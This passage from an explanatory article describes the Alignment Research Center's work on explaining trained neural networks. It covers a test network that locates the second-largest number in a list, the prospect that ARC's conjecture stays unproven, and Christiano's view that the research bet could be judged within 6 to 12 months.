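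Trained networks can provide that evidence without a theorem. One of ARC's test cases is a small network trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Every fact about this network is mathematical, so ARC can't blame a failure to explain it on the complexity of the outside world. Christiano has acknowledged that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks of this kind. Matolcsi wrote that a single method that could explain several such networks, trained on different tasks, would greatly impress him and give him hope for realistic cases.

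### If nobody settles it

ARC expects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove the conjecture even if it is true, so it may be most likely to stay open. Researchers could still learn something by proposing a specific verifier and trying to break it. For example, a sceptic of the compression verifier could look for circuits with P that seem impossible to compress, and each failure to find one would be weak evidence for ARC's view.

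The plan will probably be tested much sooner. Christiano describes ARC's current work as a specific technical bet that could fail in a way ARC would recognise. If it does fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
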